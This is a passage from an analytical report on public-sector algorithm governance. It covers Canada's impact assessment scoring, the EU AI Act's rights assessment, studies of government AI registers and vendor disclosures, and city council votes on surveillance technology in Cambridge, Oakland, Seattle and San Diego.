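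Suppose a department plans a system that decides applications for a relocation grant. The system scores 30 points for effects on people, 32 for data and 36 for everything else. The total is 98 of a possible 169, or 58 per cent, which is Level III, so a person would have to make the final decision on every application.

The department then answers the mitigation questions and earns 62 of the 77 points, just over 80 per cent. It can therefore deduct 15 per cent of 98, which leaves 83.3 points, or 49 per cent, and puts the system at Level II. Under the 2023 table, the system may decide applications alone, and the department no longer needs the deputy head's approval or training courses for staff. With 61 points, the department would have earned 79 per cent and all the Level III duties would still apply.

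The deduction does not change the impact level of most projects. It can move a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 51 and about 58 per cent, and from Level IV to Level III only if the score is between 76 and about 88 per cent. A department at 70 per cent would have the same duties whether it earned every mitigation point or none. The incentive to earn those points is therefore strongest for projects just above a boundary, where a department also gains most from judging its own safeguards generously.

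In effect, the scoring lets a department replace case-by-case review with institutional safeguards. Reviewers often miss errors, so an agency that tests its data, keeps an audit trail and runs a working appeals process may well treat people better than one that relies on a tired employee. But this depends on the department answering the assessment's questions accurately, and it has to provide documentary evidence only on request.

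A department can also qualify for the mitigation deduction without consulting anyone. If it earned all 67 points for other measures and none for consultation, it would have 87 per cent of the mitigation points, which is more than enough. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to consult clients or groups that represent them, but a department can leave out the people most likely to point out a harm the form has missed without affecting the impact level.

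Under the guidance, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it treats an unknown risk as a low one. If the grants department couldn't answer risk questions that would have added 14 of its 98 points, perhaps because a vendor wouldn't explain the algorithm, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50 per cent. That would put it at Level II without any mitigation points. The second assessment before launch should catch this if someone has found out the answers by then. A better rule would give unknown risk answers the highest score, so that the department had a reason to press the vendor.

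Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early objections that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score can be interpreted in different ways. The directive also doesn't specify how well a system has to perform. A witness who had worked on it told a parliamentary hearing that departments had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A department can therefore find bias in its tests and publish the assessment without breaching any numerical limit.

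Peer review is the main outside check on the answers. The reviewer may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose the reviewer, which creates the problem Laux sees with auditors who want repeat business.

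Under the 2023 text, experts reviewed the system, not the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest amendments, extended the review to the assessment and its supporting documents. The draft also directed departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. This would provide part of the monitoring Green wants and the kind of record Barcelona Activa lacked.

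### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. A commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* summarises the duty as falling on public authorities and on deployers that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, and the insurance part applies only to life and health cover. Most private employers that use a high-risk hiring tool therefore don't have to do an assessment. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

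The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will be used;
- the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints process.

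The assessment does not produce a score or assign a level. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, on a standard template. The European Commission has said it is preparing guidelines that include this template. If the deployer has already covered some of the points in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, the new assessment supplements the old one. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider carried out, so the company selling the system could supply much of the risk analysis.

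Article 27 requires a description of human oversight, but not evidence that it works. A deployer could accurately write that trained staff will check every result without having measured how many errors they catch. Evidence from old files can also mislead. For example, an assessment of Smart Check written before Amsterdam's pilot would probably have found the system fair.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many high-risk duties, but the contents of Article 27 seem to be intact. One amendment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 27, for high-risk systems where EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

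### Comparing the models

| | US environmental statement | AI Now proposal | Canada | EU Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The agency that wants the project | The agency that uses the system | The department that uses the system | The deployer, sometimes drawing on the provider's work |
| Do outsiders see it? | Yes, traditionally in draft, with comments | Yes, before the agency acquires the system, with comments | Yes, the final results before launch | The regulator sees the results; the public sees at most a summary |
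| Can anyone refuse? | A court can halt the project until the agency repairs the statement | People could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful system | At Level III the deputy head; at Level IV the Treasury Board | Nobody, under Article 27 itself |
| Is it repeated? | When important new information appears | Outside researchers track effects over time | On a schedule, and when the system changes | When the deployer finds that something has changed |

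In all four models, the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment. This is probably unavoidable, for the reason Selbst gives, so the other three points matter more.

Canada is more open than the EU. Anyone can read a Canadian department's answers before the system starts. Under the AI Act, public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and banks and insurers don't have to register their assessments. However, Canada publishes much later than AI Now proposed. By the time the final results appear, the department has built or bought the system, and changing to one that critics prefer would cost more. Neither Canada nor the EU requires deployers to answer public comments, a requirement that gave opponents of environmental projects grounds to sue.

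In Canada, only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department that wants them, and it comes from the Treasury Board. The deputy head who runs the department approves Level III systems. Below Level III, the 2023 text required no approval to operate. The newer guidance has departments approve their own assessments, which makes a named official responsible for the answers but gives nobody outside the department a veto. Under Article 27, the regulator receives the results, but the deployer can start without waiting for a response. The regulator may have other powers over an unlawful system.

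Canada's clearest advantage is that its assessments are repeated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles many cases, its environment changes quickly, or it is at Level III or IV. Article 27 requires the deployer to update the assessment if it considers that any of the required points has changed or is out of date, but sets no schedule. When HMRC dropped the payroll check for the full rollout of its Child Benefit scheme, a rule like Article 27's would have helped only if HMRC had thought the change important. A scheduled review soon after the rollout would at least have made officials look at the process again, when the first wrongly suspended claimants were already complaining.

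## What filed assessments and public registers show

Canada's questionnaire and the EU's assessment both depend on deployers answering carefully. Several studies have examined what agencies and vendors file. The documents suggest that a duty to publish is much better at getting agencies to reveal that a system exists than at getting them to explain how they control it.

Much of the close reading comes from one group. Dipto Das, a computing researcher, led its studies of Canada's federal register, a Canadian visa system and the US federal inventories. All three use the same framework, which separates the organisation around a system, the algorithm and the judgement of the staff who use it. In the two register studies, the team did not measure whether different people would code the entries the same way, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

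### Which systems reach the list

In November 2025 Canada published its first register of AI across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting the systems by user and by developer and coding their descriptions. The entries come from 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. The others may use no AI, or may use tools they don't regard as AI.

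The immigration department's Chinook shows how much a register's coverage can depend on the definition of AI. Officers have used the tool since 2018 to see visa files in condensed form, and immigration lawyers have complained of generic refusals. Das and colleagues did not find it in the register under that name. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's position that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and is not AI. That may be correct, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know how an officer read their file. Chinook is also older than the systems that Canada's directive covers, so it would probably not need an impact assessment even if the department called it AI.

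Australia's Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, looked more broadly for automated decisions of any kind, including simple calculators. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes an October 2025 review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. The reviewers searched each agency's website as a member of the public might. Four agencies disclosed that they use automated decision-making, nine mentioned it without confirming that they use it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

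The figure of four in 23 may understate the share of agencies using automation that disclose it. The reviewers did not ask the agencies whether they automate anything, and OAIC notes that authority to automate does not prove use. The reviewers found outside evidence of automation at only two of the 19 agencies that disclosed nothing definite. The share of agencies using automation that disclose it therefore lies between four in 23 and four in six.

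An agency can also make an accurate statement about AI without mentioning its other automated systems. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an Australian regulator that promised not to use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true because a formula can calculate a fee without AI. A register limited to AI would miss that portal, and could also have missed Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to claim back welfare payments. A royal commission found that Robodebt had not followed the law on calculating income.

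US federal AI inventories grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Some of that growth probably reflects fuller reporting, because the early lists were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some agencies had omitted required facts, such as whether a system was already in use, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security then submitted its 2023 inventory in response, and GAO still found gaps.

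More recent audits have found omissions too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory did not include all of the agency's uses of AI. The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, but GAO reported that 65 of them were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see fewer than half. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its officials believed they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

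### How a new label removes the questions

Agencies also decide how serious each system on the US list is, which determines the questions they must answer about it. In 2024 agencies labelled uses that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. For 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) merged these labels into a single "high-impact" category, and agencies had to answer questions about testing, staff training, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses in that category. A middle category covers uses that an agency presumes to be high-impact but then decides are not, and the agency must give a written reason for that decision. It does not have to give a reason if it classifies a use as "not high-impact" from the start.

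The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so Das and colleagues matched entries by title, description and office, first with software and then by hand for doubtful pairs. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. Agencies had rated 272 of these as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, 228 of the 272 were high-impact, 16 were in the middle category and 28 were not high-impact. In total, 44 uses, about one in six, left the strictest category. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 that became not high-impact.

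The totals don't establish that this is avoidance, though it looks like it. Of the 1,045 linked uses that agencies had rated as neither rights- nor safety-impacting, 902 were later rated not high-impact. Most of the other 143 presumably moved into one of the two categories above, which would be about three times as many as the 44 that left the strictest category. Some of those 44 may have been corrections of an over-cautious first rating, but outsiders can't tell unless the agency explains the change.

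Some individual cases look worse. The Justice Department described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool, identically in 2024 and 2025, yet moved it from rights-impacting to the middle category. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, in the same department, did not.

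The written reasons for entries in the middle category were often generic. Agencies gave reasons for 109 of the 110 entries, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, beginning "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions", for all 32 of its entries.

That sentence repeats the official definition. Under that definition, if an employee weighs a score alongside other evidence, the agency can argue that the score is not the principal basis for the decision. DHS made a similar argument for a tool whose results officers may use only as investigative leads, but did not explain how analysts weigh a match. An agency can thus cite its reviewers to avoid the question of whether it has trained them. The EU's exemption for systems that don't replace or influence a human assessment has the same weakness.

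### Blank and copied answers

Many entries are incomplete even in the strictest category. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses (44.9 per cent), 94 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1 per cent of high-impact uses. The Justice Department answered the training question "in progress" every time, and the VA never answered it.

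The training figure is low partly because the VA left entries blank. The percentages imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses, at least 94 of them the VA's, so the share at other agencies was probably three in ten or more, which is still low. The VA's blanks prevent outsiders from checking whether its staff are trained, but they are not evidence that staff are untrained. Its list includes ultrasound machines, whose operators have almost certainly had some training.

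Das and colleagues also counted answers that appeared or disappeared, looking only at linked uses that had to answer the same question in both years:

| Question | Uses that had to answer | Answers gained | Justice Department's share | Answers lost | VA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
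| Does it have security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Across four such questions, the Justice Department accounted for 89 per cent of the new answers and the VA for 84 per cent of those that disappeared. The changes probably reflect how the two departments handled their paperwork more than changes to hundreds of systems. For example, in 2024 the VA described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. In 2025 it left those questions blank, with no indication that the system had changed.

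Answering more questions did not always mean giving more information. Among entries that required an answer about demographic variables, the share left blank fell from 57.6 to 34.5 per cent, but the number in which the agency named the variables also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies instead gave a general assurance that they complied with the law.

### What agencies leave out about reviewers

For the 2024 inventory, agencies were asked whether each system could act without direct human involvement, and they answered "no" for more than 60 per cent of the entries. For 2025, OMB dropped this question, the one that most directly established whether a person was involved before an output took effect.

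Canada's register has a similar gap. About 86.3 per cent of its systems are for government employees. Many of these are office software, such as translation tools, chatbots and legal research tools, but a tool for staff can still have serious effects on the public, as the DWP's advances model does. The border agency's SSAName3 flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The agency wrote almost nothing in the entry about how officers review or interpret the flags.

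Das and colleagues found that departments rarely described training, even for tools whose users must set thresholds or interpret probabilities. Many departments also did not mention error or uncertainty. The researchers interpret these omissions as presenting AI as reliable equipment and leaving its failures to front-line staff. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that the fields they list include a system's description, users, status, data sources, developer and results, but not training or review. A department could complete all of these fields without revealing whether staff may override the system.

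Completed impact assessments are also scarce in the register. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. A person affected by one of those tools would therefore usually find no assessment. The 4 per cent isn't a compliance rate, because the Canadian directive may not cover some of the tools.

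### An assessment and the people it describes

One public Canadian assessment covers a system that sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. Officers make all the refusals and still screen the automatically approved applicants for admissibility. They don't know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis, a precaution the DWP also takes.

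The immigration department's answers put the system at Level II, the highest level at which the directive allows decisions without human involvement. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can only approve applications. Das and colleagues compared the assessment and its peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. The department gave little detail about which features the model uses or how the sorting affects an applicant's result. It listed bias tests, audit trails and logs of human overrides, but noted repeatedly that many of these records are not public.

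The peer review is more informative. The National Research Council, a federal research body, identified the model as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple splits that a person can follow. It described how the department had trained and tested the model, approved of retraining it every three months, and recommended trying more complex models. The department replied that it had kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. An outsider can read both the advice and the reason for rejecting it, which is more than most register entries offer. But the council mainly examined the modelling rather than how officers decide.

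To find out how applicants experience the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics. Three of these topics, with about 5 per cent of the posts, dealt with these visas. One person quoted a refusal sent to a friend who had needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and had declared C$1,500 for the stop. Another wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman worried that her parents would not get visas before the birth.

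These roughly 160 posts are weak evidence about the algorithm, because people with problems are more likely to post and applicants don't know how the system sorted them. However, the department's claim of "little to no impact" also lacks public evidence. If the system puts an application in a slower group, the applicant may miss a job or a birth even if an officer eventually approves it. The department could test its claim by publishing waiting times and refusal rates for each group, but the questionnaire evidently did not require this.

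### Vendors describe their own products

Agencies that buy a system often depend on the vendor for information about it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a form with 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Two researchers scored the forms from one to three, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

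Vendors were good at explaining what their products are for, and 16 forms earned full marks for this. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest score. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Vendors reported no performance results in 21 forms, 18 of which named a measure without giving a number. Another vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy from internal testing, but no vendor reported results on public test data that a buyer could compare.

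The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so vendors treat them as a chance to attract customers. Vendors also worry about legal risk and what competitors might learn, much as Selbst predicted for companies that write impact assessments. The coalition mainly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues worked closely with the coalition as volunteers, so they have some reason to judge the form favorably, and their criticism carries more weight as a result.

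One vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". The buyer can cite the same review as its safeguard, and then neither party has to test whether it works.

Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting a conversation. An official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it, and the two could then work on improving the system. This supports asking vendors in private first. But a private exchange would leave the public with even less to read, so an agency that did this would need to publish what it learned before signing the contract.

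### Assessments that come late, and systems that change

Agencies sometimes leave the assessment until a system is running. DHS, for example, listed an AI résumé-screening tool that was already in use and wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". According to press coverage that Das and colleagues cite, the VA completed its risk-management answers for most uses only after an April 2026 deadline, and reclassified the others so that the answers were no longer required.

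For systems that predate a reporting duty, a late assessment is unavoidable, but it can still do some good if the agency is willing to act on the result. It is harder to tell whether agencies do so than whether they left answers blank. In July 2026 DHS retired four uses, including Hurricane Score, which staff had used in managing individual cases and which could lead to stricter or looser requirements for a person.

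DHS's entries for Hurricane Score changed before the tool was retired. In 2024 DHS named both false positives and bias as sources of error, and reported a way to contest the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the inputs, and said the law precluded an appeal. An assessment may have led DHS to improve the model by removing country of origin, or DHS may have changed only the form. Das and colleagues report no cause for the retirement, and an agency can drop a tool because of an assessment, a lawsuit, an expired contract or a better product. Amsterdam's decision to scrap Smart Check is easier to interpret because the city ran a pilot and published what went wrong.

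Filed assessments and public registers also probably understate how often an assessment leads officials to reconsider a project. An official who reads a draft assessment and abandons the project early may leave no public entry, while a weak assessment of a running system stays visible for years. Requiring agencies to record abandoned projects and the reasons for abandoning them would reduce this undercount.

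### What the documents cannot reveal

An answer can disappear from a US inventory for at least four reasons. OMB may have removed the question, the agency may have reclassified the use, the agency may have left the answer blank, or the system may have changed. Das and colleagues point out that only the last reflects a change in what the government does with AI, and that the latest file would look the same in all four cases.

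Even a full answer may not reflect what an agency does. The Justice Department could have reviewed each tool carefully before using its copied sentence, and busy staff could ignore an oversight procedure that an entry describes in detail. Readers also can't tell from an entry how often employees override a system or whether they are right when they do. Canada's immigration department logs overrides, so it has some of this information, but the public doesn't.

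Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a stated reason and evidence for every reclassification, and separate codes for unanswered questions, pending updates and answers withheld by law. They also want agencies to document when review happens, what evidence reviewers see, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject an output. These changes would make it much harder for an agency to remove a system from scrutiny unnoticed.

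Even with a better form, the agency would still be writing its own account. GAO's auditors found uses missing from the IRS inventory, which readers could not have found from the published list alone. A legislature that wants these documents to constrain agencies would need to pay someone to compare a sample of entries with the agency's files and with what its staff do.

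## City council votes on surveillance technology

Some American cities have ordinances that require the police and other departments to win a council vote before they buy or use surveillance technology, such as cameras that read number plates. This lets elected councils refuse a system, a power that publishing an assessment doesn't give anyone. Green takes these ordinances as a model for approving algorithms. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a count of 25 jurisdictions that had passed some version by 2021.

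### The procedure in Cambridge

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its ordinance unanimously in December 2018, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties group that had worked on it for more than two years. The City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019) turned the ordinance into forms and deadlines. According to that policy and Green's summary of the law, a proposal goes through these steps:

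1. A department that wants a new surveillance tool writes an impact report. It describes how the tool works, its purpose, where and when the department will use it, its effect on privacy, and its cost. If the city's general policy doesn't cover the tool, the department also drafts rules on who may see the data and how long to keep it.
2. The city publishes the report, and the council discusses it at a meeting open to the public.
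3. The council approves or rejects the proposal. If the department later wants to use the tool for a new purpose, in a new manner or in a new place, it has to come back with a new report.
4. Each year the department reports on complaints, rule violations, data sharing, costs, whether the tool worked, and whether it affected some communities more than others. The city manager, who runs the administration, sends these reports to the council by 1 March.

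The police have two important exceptions. In an emergency, they can use a new tool first and report it within 90 days of the emergency ending. They can also get surveillance data from outside bodies, or share it with them, without asking the council, so a police force that couldn't get approval for plate readers might still search a neighbouring town's plate-reader data.

Under an April 2018 draft of the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018), a council that found a tool's costs too high in its yearly review could only recommend changes to the city manager or ask for a further report. The ACLU of Massachusetts objected that this was insufficient. The problem resurfaced in 2025, when the police asked for drones and a city lawyer told a committee that the adopted ordinance did not explicitly let the council revoke an approval. Cambridge Day's *Possibility of police drones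 surfaces legal dispute* (2025) quotes her as saying that "once the Stir [impact report] is approved, then the Stir is approved".

### Approvals and second thoughts

In February 2025 the council voted six to three for 15 to 20 plate readers, approved a device for unlocking phones, and sent the drones to the committee, The Harvard Crimson reported. That October it voted to stop using the plate readers, amid worries about data security and federal law enforcement. According to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025), the city removed 16 readers late that month and then ended its contract with Flock Safety, which supplied them. In practice, then, the council stopped the use of a tool it had approved, whether or not it had the formal power to revoke that approval.

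In May 2026 the council voted to remove ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that alerts the police to possible gunshots. The police had used it since 2014, four years before the ordinance. According to Cambridge Day's *Council drops ShotSpotter in close vote* (2026), five members voted for removal, two voted against and two voted "present". The police put the false positive rate at 65 per cent. The acting police commissioner wanted to keep the system and cited a shooting that nobody had reported by phone, but her department's report showed that a patrol had heard the shots too. The council's order asks the city manager, who had also argued against removal, to have the police remove the sensors within 90 days.

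Seattle's records contain fewer signs of resistance. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists five groups of impact reports, all of which the council has approved. The register covers only adopted reports and can't show proposals that departments withdrew, so it doesn't rule out council influence.

Most technology proposals in Seattle never reach the city council. The city's privacy office reviewed 104 technologies and projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). The office decided that one was a surveillance technology needing a new impact report, and that 13 others were covered by existing reports or exemptions. Many of the remaining 90 were probably ordinary software, but officials make that classification, as they do in the US federal inventories,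 and the council votes only on what they send it.

Councillors also depend on the department for their facts. Government Technology reported that Seattle's first two reports, on traffic cameras and plate readers, each ran to about 150 dense pages, and that a committee put off its vote partly for that reason. Bick (2024), in the Northwest Asian Weekly, cites a Real Change News investigation which found that a later police report left out detailed surveillance of people during the 2020 protests. An intelligence sergeant had warned in an internal email that the public account was "not accurate". The council approved the report seven months later. The public meeting and the vote could not have exposed the omission unless someone with access to police files had checked the report against them.

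Public comment is a poor substitute for such a check, and councils can disregard it. When Seattle's then mayor, Bruce Harrell, proposed a pilot of new police surveillance technology, he told the council that the city had received more than 1,000 comments but didn't say how many were favourable. The Urbanist reported that a community working group described them as "overwhelmingly negative". The city went ahead. New York University's Policing Project has since audited the police centre that monitors the cameras and recommended limits, including requiring investigators to get a warrant to search the footage, according to Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*. The audit would have been more useful before the council voted, but it would have been hard to do then because the centre didn't exist yet.

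### Advisory boards without a veto

In some cities, an advisory board examines each proposal before the council does. Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port. The city council may approve a tool only after considering the commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena regard Oakland as the strongest of their three cases because its law makes consultation a condition of approval.

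Oakland's city council can approve a surveillance contract that the city's commission opposes. In October 2025 the commission voted four to two against a $2.25 million contract with Flock, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The next month, more than 100 people signed up to speak at a council committee, most of them against the contract, and the committee tied two to two, Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported. The full council approved the contract in December. The opponents did gain a requirement that the police invite bids from other companies during the two-year contract, according to *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras* from Kurrant, a minor news site.

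San Diego made a similar decision a few weeks earlier. Its Privacy Advisory Board recommended on 5 November that the city stop using Flock's plate readers. A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard this advice, and the council then reauthorised the readers, 10News reported.

A council is entitled to overrule its advisory board, since voters can remove councillors but not board members. The boards' limited capacity to investigate should matter more than whether councils follow their advice. Oakland's nine commissioners are volunteers with no full-time staff to get information from departments. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board received Flock's master contract on the afternoon of 10 March 2026 and reviewed it only briefly before advising the council that month.

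The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) nevertheless noticed that three proposals before the council, added to the plate readers already in use, would have put the police's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single company's platform. Separate votes on each tool could easily miss this. In May the council sent the video feeds to a committee for further review. A report by the City of Berkeley (2026) also records a unanimous vote for changes to the police's planned investigative software, including stronger audits and clearer limits on who may use it. It isn't clear how much of this the board caused. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code (2018), the council may approve a tool only if it judges that no feasible alternative would be similarly useful with less effect on civil rights and liberties.

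### Tools already in use

San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after a controversy over streetlight cameras that the city had not disclosed. Departments had a year to get approval for the tools they were already using. City staff counted more than 300, according to StateScoop, and Times of San Diego reports that they ranged from drones to internet search engines. In 2023 the council extended the deadline to September 2026.

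Reviewing 300 tools in the three extra years would have meant finishing about eight a month. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the city had reviewed only one, a network of police cameras and plate readers, and that the review took eight months. Officials blamed the ordinance's unclear language. Some advocates blamed the city, which had not produced a definitive list of its tools or filled a long-vacant seat on the board. In March 2026, more than three years after the council passed the ordinance, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) issued version 1.0 of its compliance guide.

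The council responded to the backlog by narrowing the law. KPBS (2024) reported that the council voted six to two for amendments in January 2024, and that a committee chair said she would bring more "as often as we need". According to Courthouse News, the changes exempted security cameras at public facilities, city staff on federal task forces, and a police database whose information US Customs and Border Protection can also access. The first exemption looks sensible, and Cambridge's draft had a similar one. The other two removed scrutiny of data that could reach federal agencies, which is what has most worried residents of several cities.

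The backlog barely affected the departments, because they could keep using unreviewed tools while they waited. If they had to stop using those tools at the deadline, they would have a strong reason to submit their reports, but residents might lose services they depend on, as disabled people in Arkansas did when a court barred the care formula. Seattle's method of reviewing tools in groups seems better than either approach. A city could review the most intrusive group first and withdraw only those tools if the department missed its deadline.

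### Emergencies and lawsuits

A department can lawfully avoid a council vote if the emergency exception is loose enough. Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without the council's approval. After years of protest, the council passed an ordinance in 2021 requiring a public hearing and a vote for new surveillance technology. But the police can proceed without that vote in "exigent circumstances", and Pandey and Saxena report that the ordinance left the police to define the term. Cambridge's draft ordinance was tighter, requiring a good-faith belief that an emergency threatened death, injury or significant property damage, and a report to the council afterwards.

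Someone has to enforce the rule when a department breaks it. The Cambridge draft gave enforcement to the city manager, whose own departments must comply. In Oakland, the organisation Secure Justice sued in 2021, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the privacy commission had requested. A former commissioner has since sued as well, alleging that the police broke their own data-sharing rules. A lawsuit is slow and costs money, but in Oakland it gave outsiders a way to press the city over documents that the volunteer commissioners had failed to get by asking.

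Some council votes do not bind the executive. Denver's mayor extended a contract for Flock cameras after the council had unanimously rejected it, according to EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against the cameras.

### Benefit and child-protection algorithms

The existing ordinances probably would not cover most algorithms that decide about benefits. Cambridge's draft included predictive policing software but exempted information that people knowingly submit to receive city services. A fraud score calculated from benefit claims might fall under that exemption. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) concluded that most American technology legislation was failing to manage automated decision systems. A city council also has no power over a state's Medicaid formula or a national benefits agency, so a county board or a legislature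 with many more systems to consider would have to hold the vote.

Even an elected body with the power to decide would hear from fewer of the people affected. Residents can see a camera on a pole, and about 30 of them spoke against ShotSpotter in Cambridge, some through recordings because they feared retaliation. A parent may never learn that a child-protection tool has scored them. Allegheny County's tool followed four years of preparation, including an ethical review and meetings with "external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena identify these as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, and none of the documents the two examined lists affected families as participants. Some families may have attended a public meeting without being named, but the record does not show that officials considered their objection to treating poverty as a sign of risk. Presenters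 reassured the public that the tool used only data the county already had, which would not reassure someone who objected to how the county used it.

The Cambridge impact report would need different questions for this purpose. It covers privacy and cost but has no specific question about how often the tool is wrong, which is probably the most important thing to know about a benefits score. The council would need test results of the kind Green proposes and someone independent to explain them, and vendors would have to let the agency publish the results. A Lawfare review of 14 local surveillance laws found that the procedures showed promise, but that cities needed to do more to stop companies from using non-disclosure agreements to shield their products from scrutiny.

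Two parts of the procedure would transfer well to algorithmic decisions. The first is the rule that a department must return to the council when it changes how it uses a technology, which could cover a new threshold or a retrained model. If an elected body had approved ICE's original tool, this rule might have caught the removal of the option to recommend release. The second is the yearly report on unequal effects. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis of the Allegheny tool, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children in the rate of reports selected for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9 per cent. A council that received both figures every year could ask why the county relied on staff to correct the same disparity case by case, and could allow continued use of the model only if the county repaired it.

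## Approving algorithms before use, on the model of medicines

A city council can refuse a surveillance tool, but few councillors can test one, and each city considering the same product has to assess it from scratch. For medicines, one national regulator examines the evidence for each new drug, and the company can't sell it anywhere in the country until the regulator approves it. In the United States this regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a similar agency for algorithms that are complex and dangerous enough to need one.

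### How drug approval works

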